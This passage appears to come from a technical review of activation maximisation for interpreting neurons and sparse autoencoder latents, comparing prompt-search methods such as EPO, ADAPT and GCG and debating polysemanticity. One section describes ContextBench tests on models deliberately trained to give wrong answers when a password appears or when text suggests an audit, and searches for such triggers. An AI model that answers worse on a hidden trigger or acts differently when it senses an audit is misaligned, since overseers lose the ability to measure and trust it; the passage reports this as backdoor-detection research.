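One backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position. But the gradient describes tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large one. Suppose the embedding is a single number $z$ and the activation is $4z - z^2$. At $z = 0$ the gradient is 4, so the estimated gain is 4 for a token at 1 and 20 for a token at 5. The actual results are a gain of 3 for the first token and a loss of 5 for the second. Researchers therefore use the estimate only to make a shortlist, then run the model on some of the shortlisted prompts and keep the best.

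Cardoso and colleagues tested the shortlist on 50 sparse autoencoder latents. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates at each position, those near the top improved the prompt barely more often than those near the bottom, but they accounted for a disproportionately large share of the total gain. The estimates were also too low for many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

A noisy gradient estimate is still more useful than none. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) searched for prompts that move a model's internal activity away from directions associated with unwanted habits, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. They tested three models on three habits. In all nine combinations, prompts from gradient-guided swaps reduced the habit more than prompts from random swaps.

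### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Prompts that maximise activation alone are usually gibberish, and how much fluency a researcher should demand differs from neuron to neuron. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, therefore search for several compromises at once. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), scores a prompt $t$ by

$$L_\lambda(t) = a(t) - \lambda\, C(t).$$

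Here $C(t)$ is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln P$ over the tokens, where $P$ is the probability the language model assigns to each token given the preceding tokens. Predictable text has a low cross-entropy. Twelve-token pieces of ordinary text average 3.7 under Pythia-12B, and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as reasonably normal. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts.

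A run works as follows:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens, and assign eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one token with a token from the shortlist.
4. From all 256 new prompts, choose the best one for each of the eight values of $\lambda$. The same prompt may win several places.
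5. Repeat for 300 steps. Every 30 steps, draw a value of $\lambda$ at random, keep the best prompt for it and delete the others.

Thompson and colleagues added the deletions because the search often got stuck. They call these deletions restarts, although the search continues from a survivor instead of from new noise. A deletion can still help the search leave a peak, because the survivor may be a fluent prompt with a lower activation, and its descendants can climb toward a different one. The remaining prompts are much worse just after a deletion, but within ten steps they are typically better than before the deletion at every level of fluency.

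### Sixty runs on one neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, starting each run from different random prompts. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6.

Almost all the phrases that activate the neuron above 5 introduce examples. They include "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and "so if", the Spanish word "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple". Combining several of these phrases can activate the neuron even more strongly, as in "ie for example". This is another blend of facets, and a search through ordinary text would be unlikely to find it because hardly anyone would write it.

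The neuron is polysemantic, and many other kinds of prompts excite it to activations below 5. A run that stopped at 2.4 may therefore have found a prompt unrelated to examples. A researcher who ran the search only once could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron, and would have had no evidence from that run that activations four times as high were possible.

Even the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly don't always share one idea. Prompts that strongly activated neuron 1000 in layer 3 contained words such as "nodal" and "subsystem", list numbers such as "1:", or the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues couldn't work out what connected them.

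These differences in height are better evidence of separate stopping points than differences in wording would be. The neuron in layer 3 depends mostly on the last few tokens. If the first eight of 12 tokens didn't matter, about $4 \times 10^{37}$ prompts would have the same ending and the same activation. They would form a level ridge connected by single-token swaps, and two prompts on it could differ in all eight of those tokens. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) describes a way to explore such ridges from dataset examples. The method removes the tokens that a neuron doesn't need, replaces the important ones with likely substitutes, and joins the sequences that still activate the neuron into a graph.

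### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues designed their method, ADAPT, around the ways in which earlier searches got stuck. It differs from EPO in three respects.

The first is how it chooses starting prompts. ADAPT uses beam search, which builds many short texts token by token and keeps the most promising after each addition. The language model suggests likely next tokens. Because ADAPT measures activation at the last token, it also inserts tokens in the middle of the text. If a latent responded only to the word "foo", adding tokens only at the end would lead to "foo foo foo", even if a different word before a single "foo" would activate the latent more.

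ADAPT then improves ten prompts in three groups. Each group has two places reserved for its best prompts, regardless of how well the other groups do. The remaining places go to the prompts that have improved most on their group's previous best, but no group can take more than twice its share.

Finally, in about half of its steps, ADAPT takes replacements from the gradient's shortlist. In the others, it takes tokens to which the language model assigns high probability at that position, which can include useful tokens that the gradient ranks too low.

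Cardoso and colleagues tested four methods on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. They chose latents that differed in how often they respond, how many different tokens excite them, and whether they respond to single tokens or to longer passages. Besides ADAPT and EPO, they tested Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which swaps tokens without any fluency penalty, and BEAST, a beam search without gradients. The table gives the share of latents for which the method in each row reached a higher activation:

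| Method | Against GCG | Against BEAST | Against EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |
| EPO | 36.8% | 49.8% | – |

ADAPT is clearly the best of the four methods, but GCG found a stronger prompt for 29.6% of the latents, so ADAPT missed the global maximum for at least those. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two often failed on different latents, which helps explain why a combination works well.

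### Different results from the same start

Plain gradient ascent on an image leads from each start to one end point. Token search tries a random selection of swaps, so the same starting prompt can lead to different peaks on different runs, which means the peaks' basins of attraction overlap.

Cardoso and colleagues measured the effect with GCG on 50 latents from the last three layers, mostly difficult ones. They ran the search three times from each of two starting prompts. For each prompt, they divided the difference between the highest and lowest final activations by the activation of the latent's best dataset example. The median was 0.20, so if the best dataset example had an activation of 50, the highest and lowest of three runs from one prompt would typically differ by 10.

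The starting prompt also mattered. Starting from a fluent text that the language model had written led to higher activations than starting from a string of random tokens in 62% of the comparisons. This is only modest evidence that fluent starts are better in general. The test used a single prompt of each kind, and Cardoso and colleagues had picked these two because they had the highest and lowest average results among six starts in the main test.

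Saini and colleagues compared random starting points with short phrases related to the habit they wanted to reduce. Starting from the phrases produced more fluent prompts that were almost as effective. This supports starting from language, though they measured the model's behaviour rather than the activation of one latent.

### Why a population can end up with one idea

EPO keeps eight prompts, but they don't work like eight independent searches, because they all compete for the same places. Suppose one prompt has an activation of 3 and a cross-entropy of 6, while another has an activation of 2 and a cross-entropy of 7. The first scores higher for every $\lambda$:

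$$3 - 6\lambda > 2 - 7\lambda.$$

If their altered copies keep this order, the first prompt's copies take both places in the next step and the search from the second prompt ends. This happens even if a few more swaps would have taken the second prompt to an activation of 10. The different values of $\lambda$ help keep more fluent prompts in the search, but not prompts about a different subject.

Thompson and colleagues list seven prompts from a single run on a neuron in layer 12, with activations from 4.61 to 6.78. The most fluent prompt looks almost like ordinary English and the one with the highest activation is gibberish, but all seven contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", so they are variants of one prompt.

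Independent groups avoid this loss. If one line of search in five leads to the highest peak, and early activation doesn't predict which, six separate searches have a 74% chance of finding it. A population that soon keeps only one line has a 20% chance. Separate groups also give the researcher several prompts, which may show different facets. But each group gets only part of the compute, so global selection is better when early activation reliably predicts which line will end highest.

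Cardoso and colleagues blame global selection for EPO's weak results. I think they are probably right, but their test doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Their version of GCG improved six prompts independently and counted the best. EPO also had a fluency penalty and ran for only 50 steps, compared with 300 in the original experiments. ADAPT differs from both in how it starts, changes and groups its prompts.

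### Fluency and readability

In images, starting with a strong blur and relaxing it can lead to better peaks. Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty would similarly help in text by smoothing over the small peaks where searches get stuck. They added penalties of four strengths to GCG and ran it on the 50 difficult latents. Stronger penalties led to lower activations across the whole set.

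A blur removes many weak peaks, but a fluency penalty can create new ones, which may explain the failure. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word made of two tokens. Replacing either token alone leaves a broken word and makes the text much less fluent, while replacing both could improve fluency and activation together. ADAPT still includes a fluency penalty but keeps it weak until late in the search.

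The penalty didn't make prompts easier to interpret either. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, compared prompts for 60 latents with each latent's explanation and dataset examples. They gave 1 point if they saw no pattern and 5 if the pattern was obvious and matched the examples. GCG's ratings were about the same with and without the penalty, and ADAPT's were significantly higher.

For GCG, a prompt's activation correlated with its rating at 0.645, and nearly all prompts that beat the best dataset example were easy to interpret. With images, by contrast, a search without a regulariser can reach a very high activation with a picture that looks like noise. The difference is probably that each token is already a readable unit, so a prompt that makes no sense as a sentence can still contain the word that the latent responds to.

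The correlation has limits as evidence. Some latents respond to one obvious word, which may make them easy to excite and easy to recognise. Ten of the 60 latents were in the test because a search had already beaten their dataset examples, and adding such cases can raise a correlation. The raters also judged prompts partly by how well they matched dataset examples, so a prompt that revealed a new facet could score lower.

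The link also doesn't hold for every target. Saini and colleagues found that their most effective prompts were often multilingual fragments with no clear meaning. They searched along directions that combine many properties of a text, whereas a sparse autoencoder latent ideally represents one.

### Larger jumps

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, built a set of tests for methods that search for fluent, strongly exciting text. It includes 205 sparse autoencoder latents from two language models. They argue that a search that changes one token at a time gets trapped wherever several tokens must change together, and they added two kinds of larger jumps to EPO:

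- EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to the language model GPT-4o every 50 steps and asks it for new ones.
- EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation every 15 steps, along with a random selection of the others. A second language model, which can fill gaps in the middle of a text, then rewrites the rest.

For 60% of about 100 latents in Gemma 2 2B, EPO-Inpainting found a prompt with higher activation than plain EPO did (95% confidence interval 50.5% to 69.6%). EPO-Assist did so for 57%, but its interval goes down to 47.4%, so it may be no better than EPO. Larger jumps seem to help a little. Inpainting keeps the tokens that already activate the latent, so it is probably better at improving a prompt than at finding a different facet.

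Some of the prompts showed what a latent responds to more accurately than dataset examples had. One latent's examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but the searches found prompts about famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. Another latent had a misleading description and responded mostly to the number "1".

Among the older methods, EPO beat GCG for 92.4% of latents in *ContextBench*, whereas Cardoso and colleagues found the reverse in their test of ADAPT, with GCG ahead for 63.2%. One reason for the difference is that Graham and colleagues counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which excludes most of GCG's output. But EPO also did better when they averaged over all prompts, fluent or not, reaching 3.33 times the activation of the best dataset example, against 2.18 for GCG, so the filter can't be the whole explanation. Differences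 in the number of steps and parallel prompts may account for the rest.

*ContextBench* also includes a test with a known answer. The researchers trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared, then searched for text that made wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither recovered any password of two or three tokens. If part of a password has no effect, the landscape is flat except for one narrow peak, and the gradient on the flat part doesn't show which direction the peak is in.

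Changing the target can remove such a plateau. Another model gave wrong answers when a text suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO failed to find such texts by maximising wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then used known examples to find a direction in the model's internal activity that indicated an audit. When EPO maximised activity along that direction, its prompts came much closer to the real texts. This works only if the researcher already has examples of what the search should find.

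A search can also use jumps without any gradients. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for descriptions that excite a class output of an image classifier. An image generator turns each description into a picture, the classifier scores it, and language models rewrite the description based on the score. If the score hasn't improved for three steps, the language model is instructed to try a different subject or setting. The method also keeps a record of the best descriptions, because otherwise the search could lose good ideas or go back and forth.

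### Why text runs differ more than image runs

When Xiao and Kreiman searched for images from ten different starts, the final activations for a unit typically differed by less than 10%. The 60 runs on the Pythia neuron differed by a factor of four. More runs tend to give a wider range, but if the results followed a bell curve, the range for 60 runs would be only about 1.5 times as wide as for ten.

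The searches probably fail partly because text is discrete. An image search can move gradually through intermediate pictures, while a token search has to jump directly from one token to another. The failure on two-token passwords and the small gains from larger jumps both fit this explanation. But it can't account for every failure, since the searches also usually missed the one-token password, which needed only one correct swap.

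Sparse targets also make the search harder. Many latents are inactive on almost all text, and Cardoso and colleagues compare the search for some of them to looking for a needle in a haystack. In *ContextBench*, the EPO methods did best relative to dataset examples on latents that respond to many different words. But the widest reported spread was for an ordinary neuron that responds to many kinds of text, so sparsity can't be the only reason the search is hard.

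The number of swaps tried may matter just as much. An image search uses the exact slope in every direction at each step. In the test of ADAPT, GCG tried at most 1,600 swaps for each prompt. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so more than 2.5 million prompts differ from a given ten-token prompt by one token. Many of these runs may have stopped before reaching a local maximum, at prompts that an untried swap would have improved.

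Trying all 600,000 single-token swaps of a finished prompt would show whether an EPO run stopped too early or reached a local maximum. A run tries 76,800 prompts in about 200 seconds, so this test would take about 26 minutes. If no swap raised the activation, the prompt would be a local maximum, and improving it would require changing at least two tokens at once. Trying every pair of swaps would take almost 14 years at the same speed.

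## What one maximum can say about a neuron

Suppose a researcher runs one gradient ascent on a neuron, gets a picture of a dog's snout and calls the neuron a snout detector. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The run reached a peak.
2. The peak is the highest one, or is typical of the high ones.
3. The picture at the peak describes what the neuron responds to on real inputs.

Computing the neuron's activation for the finished picture proves that at least one permitted input excites the neuron that strongly, even if the search stopped before reaching a local maximum. But calling the neuron a "snout detector" also implies that it responds mainly to snouts and much less to other things, which this one activation doesn't show.

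### Did the run reach a peak?

At a true peak, a picture contains only what matters to the neuron. Suppose that all permitted inputs have norm 1, the activation is smooth and the search uses no regulariser. The slope along the sphere is zero at the peak $x^*$, so

$$\nabla a(x^*) = c\,x^*$$

for some number $c$. Each entry of the picture is therefore proportional to how strongly the activation depends on that entry. If the run stopped on a slope, the picture and its gradient point in different directions, often because the picture still contains noise from the start.

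This gives an easy test. At a peak, the cosine of the angle between the picture and its gradient is 1, or −1 if more contrast would lower the activation. The test would detect searches that stopped on a slope, as many of Wang and Ponce's weaker searches in monkeys did, but it doesn't distinguish a peak from a saddle. For the neuron that adds two ReLUs, $u$ would also pass the test without being a peak, because the gradient there is exactly $u$.

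With a regulariser $R$, the picture at a peak is proportional to $\nabla a - \nabla R$ instead, so some of what people see in it comes from the regulariser, however long the search runs.

### Is it the highest peak, or a typical one?

A single run is a better guide to the height of the highest peak with images than with text, where restarts on one neuron reached heights that differed by a factor of four. But even the highest peak may not be typical of what the neuron responds to. If a neuron has a peak of height 1 at snouts and another of height 0.98 at car bodies, finding the highest peak doesn't show that the neuron also responds to car bodies. How often this happens depends on how many concepts a neuron carries, and researchers disagree about that.

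Much of the evidence that one neuron can respond to several concepts comes from sorting real inputs. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that, for each neuron, takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by activation and divides them into five groups by meaning. A language model then describes what each group has in common. An earlier project at OpenAI had labelled one neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", meaning it might respond to only one concept. The new method's descriptions of that neuron include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

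The method always makes five groups, so getting five doesn't prove that there are five concepts. For another neuron, almost every description mentioned units of time.

The researchers tested the descriptions by generating new text for each one and measuring how often it excited the neuron more than unrelated text did. Guessing would give 50%. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions averaged 85% and all five averaged 65%, so the other four averaged about 60%. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the best averaged 71% and the other four about 47%, which is no better than chance. Part of the gap between the best description and the others comes from choosing the best after testing. With descriptions borrowed from other neurons of GPT-2 XL, the best still reached 65%, while the average was 52%. Still, the Llama results fit neurons with one main concept at least as well as neurons with five.

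The method also ranks 512-token excerpts by their average activation. An excerpt that activates the neuron at 10 on one token and zero on the rest has about the same average as one that activates it at 0.02 on every token. The groups may therefore contain many weak responses, which a search for a maximum would miss.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) sorts inputs by how they excite a unit instead of by their meaning. For each input that strongly excites the unit, it multiplies the output of every unit in the preceding layer by its weight to measure how much each one contributed.

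Suppose a unit has three incoming weights of 2, 2 and 1. A photograph of a dog produces outputs of 1, 0 and 0.2 in the preceding layer, and one of a violin produces 0, 1 and 0.2. Both photographs give the unit an activation of 2.2, but the inputs' contributions are $(2, 0, 0.2)$ for the dog and $(0, 2, 0.2)$ for the violin, which are almost perpendicular. A clustering algorithm that determines the number of groups from the data can then separate the two photographs.

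In DINOv2, an image model, this method split one unit into two groups and another into four, each with its own kind of image. It also replaces each unit with subunits, one for each group, whose outputs add up exactly to the original activation. One could run a separate ascent on each subunit, so a weaker facet would no longer compete with a stronger one.

But different contributions don't always mean different concepts. A dog neuron that combines separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs would also split in two. Bağcı and colleagues report that the images that most excite a unit became much more alike after splitting, with the coherence score rising from 36.2 to 64.9. We would expect this if the original units mixed concepts, but dividing almost any collection into groups of similar members would also raise such a score.

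### The case for one main concept

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are much simpler than researchers had believed. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of what Cammarata calls neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

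A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a function similar to a ReLU, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as positive. A simplified version is

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x),$$

where $g$ and $u$ are perpendicular patterns of norm 1. The highest activation, 0.5, is at the blend $(g+u)/\sqrt{2}$, and the lowest, −0.5, is at $(g-u)/\sqrt{2}$. Activation maximisation finds only the first of these. A neuron whose poles each have one job may thus still have two jobs, and finding the second requires a search for the lowest activation.

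The 90% also depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to stories about other voyages and technologies of the period, such as steam engines. Cammarata explains many apparently unrelated responses as offshoots like these, which a neuron picks up during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A single optimised prompt for that neuron might show only one of these stages.

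An earlier estimate was far lower. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the increase since then to better tools and models. In the image network InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret. Changes to the architecture raised the share to 99–100% with the same model size and training data. If that is right, older image networks, which supplied much of the evidence for mixed neurons, may be a poor guide to newer ones.

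*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), groups a neuron's activations in another Qwen model by which other parts of the network cause them and use them. Most neurons had either one such group or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

Tigges and colleagues also give a reason to concentrate on strong activations. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on every pass through the model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. The weak responses that make a neuron look mixed may therefore have little effect on what the model does.

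That figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong post, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models must keep for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons (about 14,000), and the largest needed 21.5% (about 286,000). These results show that fewer weak activations can be ignored in other models than in the Qwen model. They don't show that any neuron has several functions, since a larger model may use more concepts at once. inneratom-ai plans a further study to test the 90% estimate itself.

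### What a neuron responds to and what it contributes

Two inputs that look unrelated may excite a neuron for the same reason, which becomes clear only from its output. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, a neuron in a language model adds its activation times one fixed list of numbers $w$ to the model's internal activity:

$$a(x)\,w.$$

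Whatever excites the neuron, it changes the model's activity along the same line.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what these additions represent and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

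The 1% doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one peak. Text about passwords and text about the Gospels could each produce a separate peak, and a picture or prompt from one would be a poor guide to the other. An ordinary search would probably miss both for this neuron, because it looks for high activations and the neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative.

Researchers disagree about how many concepts a neuron carries partly because they study different things. The DINOv2 units that Bağcı and colleagues split are 768 outputs, each of which sums contributions from 3,072 neurons in the preceding layer. Such a sum can easily respond to both dogs and violins even if each neuron responds to only one concept. Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues studied neurons like those 3,072. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also studied such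 neurons in language models and found that they are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder latents.

For a typical neuron in a recent language model, a high peak is therefore likely to show the neuron's main role, at least for positive activations. This is less likely for the outputs of a whole layer or for neurons in older image networks. If the 90% figure is right, about one in ten positive poles would still be an exception, and we can't identify the exceptions from a single maximum.

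### Knowing the maximum leaves most of the function open

Even the global maximum might reveal little about how the neuron responds to ordinary inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) formalized this concern in a theorem in *Don't trust your eyes*.

They consider activations between 0 and 1, for inputs whose entries also lie between 0 and 1. Someone knows the input with the highest activation, the input with the lowest, and both values, and wants to predict the activation for any other input. One simple strategy always guesses the midpoint,

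$$\frac{a_{\max} + a_{\min}}{2},$$

and can never be wrong by more than half the range between $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other strategy can guarantee a smaller error if all we know is that the activation comes from a neural network. For any strategy, there is a network with the same highest and lowest points for which the strategy is wrong by at least half the range somewhere. It is also impossible to guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

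More knowledge about the function helps surprisingly little. The same negative result holds for piecewise affine functions, which include ReLU networks, and for functions that only rise as their inputs rise. Even an affine function, a weighted sum plus a constant, is too uncertain if it has more than one input. Compare

$$a_1(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad a_2(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2.$$

Both functions have their maximum of 1 at $(1, 1)$ and their minimum of 0 at $(0, 0)$, but at $(1, 0)$ the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1.

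This example depends on the limits on the input. If the experimenter fixes the norm instead, the best input for an affine neuron is proportional to its weights, so the highest and lowest points determine the whole function. The limits can't rescue the general case, though. On a sphere, the neurons

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x)^n$$

all have their maximum of 1 at $u$, whatever the power $n$. For an input 30 degrees away from $u$, the activation is 0.87 if $n = 1$, 0.65 if $n = 3$ and less than 0.001 if $n = 50$. The same optimised picture could thus belong to a neuron that responds to almost anything resembling $u$ or to one that accepts only near-perfect copies. If $n$ is 2 or more, adding a second term such as $0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot x)^3$ would leave the maximum at $u$ too.

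The theorem shows that every strategy for predicting a neuron's other responses from a maximum fails on at least one network, so none is guaranteed to work. Training may rarely produce such networks, so the theorem doesn't show that these predictions usually fail. Researchers also usually have other evidence about the neuron, such as dataset examples. Without such evidence, an optimised image can't justify a claim about other inputs.

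### Do optimised images take the same path?

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether a real network processes optimised images the same way it processes photographs. They used the class outputs of Inception-V1 because it is clear what these units should respond to. If the optimised picture for "cat" excites the cat output for the same reasons as a photograph does, both should activate similar units in earlier layers.

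For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They then rescaled it so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two photographs of different classes scored 0. The score for an optimised image and a photograph of the same class stayed close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. Before that rise, the cat picture was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a flower or a pizza was.

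Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because an optimised picture can have unusual colours and fine textures and still show the right object. But the low scores continued into layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should activate many of the same units as a photograph of one.

It isn't clear how much of the difference matters to the final output. The correlation covers every unit in a layer, including many that have no influence on the cat output. Photographs of cats and pizzas also share properties that an optimised picture lacks, such as natural lighting and blurred backgrounds. Their absence could lower the picture's score and hide a similarity in the few units that detect cats.

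A more direct test could use the method of Bağcı and colleagues to compute how much each unit in the preceding layer contributes to the neuron's activation, both for the optimised image and for each dataset example. If the optimised image fell into one of the groups that the dataset examples form, it would probably excite the neuron in the same way as the examples in that group. If it fell far from every group, the third premise would be in serious doubt for that neuron.

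Geirhos and colleagues also showed that anyone able to modify a network can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing how it handles photographs. They recommend using optimized images to explore what a neuron might respond to, not to confirm it, and always combining them with other methods such as dataset examples.

### Triggers that no dataset contains

Defenders of optimisation can reply that real inputs are sometimes the wrong standard. An auditor checking whether any input could trigger an unwanted response needs to look beyond natural inputs, because an attacker could construct an unnatural one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* acknowledges that a method based on dataset examples can miss patterns that are rare or absent in the dataset.

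Such triggers exist. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words, then used the descriptions to write new text. This text excited the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The result shows that even an enormous collection can leave out the strongest inputs, but not that a single gradient ascent would find them, because the agents worked from descriptions instead. The texts were also good evidence about the neurons' ordinary behaviour, because a judge model used the same descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

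For an auditor, finding one trigger proves that a problem exists, even if the trigger isn't at the global maximum. Failing to find one proves much less, because a search that ends at a harmless picture may have missed the basin of a harmful one.

### Sampling a distribution instead

Instead of looking for one best picture, Zhou and colleagues propose describing how a unit would change the mix of natural images if strongly exciting images became more common. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of each natural image. Their new distribution is

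$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 0$, the distribution is just that of natural images. As $\beta$ rises, images with a high activation gain weight at the expense of the others.

The exponential follows from a simple requirement. Suppose we want a distribution whose average activation is at least some number $m$, but which otherwise stays as close as possible to natural images. If we measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

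$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

the solution is exactly $q_\beta$, with $\beta$ set by the choice of $m$.

The neuron with a peak of height 1 at $u$ and a peak of height 0.8 at $v$ shows what $\beta$ does. Imagine that one natural image in a million shows $u$, 100 show $v$, and the rest don't excite the neuron at all. The shares are then:

| $\beta$ | Images of $u$ | Images of $v$ | Other images | Average activation |
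|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 22.6% | 75.7% | 0.20 |
| 15 | 15.9% | 79.2% | 4.9% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 35.3% | 64.6% | 0.1% | 0.87 |
| 30 | 80.1% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 0.96 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.00 |

At moderate $\beta$, most of the sample shows $v$, which excites the neuron less than $u$ but is much more common. The weight of $u$ relative to $v$ grows as $e^{0.2\beta}$, so raising $\beta$ eventually removes $v$ and leaves only $u$, the global maximum. A perfect search for the best input would therefore show $u$, even though 99% of the neuron's strong responses to natural images are to $v$.

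What the dataset examples show can change more abruptly when we choose them by a cutoff. If we keep all images with an activation above 0.79, 100 out of 101 show $v$, but if we raise the cutoff to 0.81, none do. This sensitivity is one of Zhou and colleagues' main objections to fixed thresholds.

Their other objection is to optimisation itself. Maximising $a(x) - R(x)$ finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{a(x) - R(x)}$, but in many dimensions the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. If images were pure noise, with each of 150,528 entries drawn from a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable image would be uniformly grey, with a norm of zero, while almost every image drawn would have a norm close to 388.

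Reweighting a finite collection of photographs only partly solves the problem, because a high $\beta$ gives nearly all the weight to the few that excite the neuron most. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. At every step, the model predicts the finished image. Their method computes the neuron's activation for this prediction and shifts the image in the direction that increases the activation, with a strength proportional to $\beta$. Repeating the process with new noise gives a set of different images.

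They prove that this procedure samples from the right distribution under certain conditions, but it may give the wrong proportions when a neuron has several facets. Suppose that, partway through, the finished image is equally likely to be $u$ or $v$. The model then predicts their average, $(u + v)/2$, and the nudge at that stage depends on this average even though it will never be the finished image. The average has an activation of only 0.225, while $u$ and $v$ have activations of 1 and 0.8.

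Zhou and colleagues tested the method on the image model DINOv3, using latents of a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. For 100 randomly chosen latents, they compared it with MACO, a form of activation maximisation, and DiffExplainer, which optimises the prompt of an image generator. They adjusted all three to reach similar activations. Four people then saw sets of four images without knowing which method had made them, and rated how clearly each set showed a shared concept:

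| Method | Average activation | Image quality score (QualiCLIP) | Clarity, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| Diffusion sampling (Zhou and colleagues) | 16.20 | 0.58 | 2.92 |

Two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, also gave the new method the highest ratings. The six raters' written descriptions agreed slightly more for the new method's images than for the other methods' images.

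The images are clearer but not necessarily more accurate. Nobody knows what these latents really represent, and the raters didn't have to predict which new photographs would excite a latent. The image quality score also favours a generator trained to produce realistic pictures. A better test would show people the samples and ask them to predict the latent's response to new photographs, as Gu and colleagues did with a language model and dataset examples.

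Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural ones that matter for the model's behaviour. An auditor looking for those unnatural images would still need a search that isn't restricted to natural ones.
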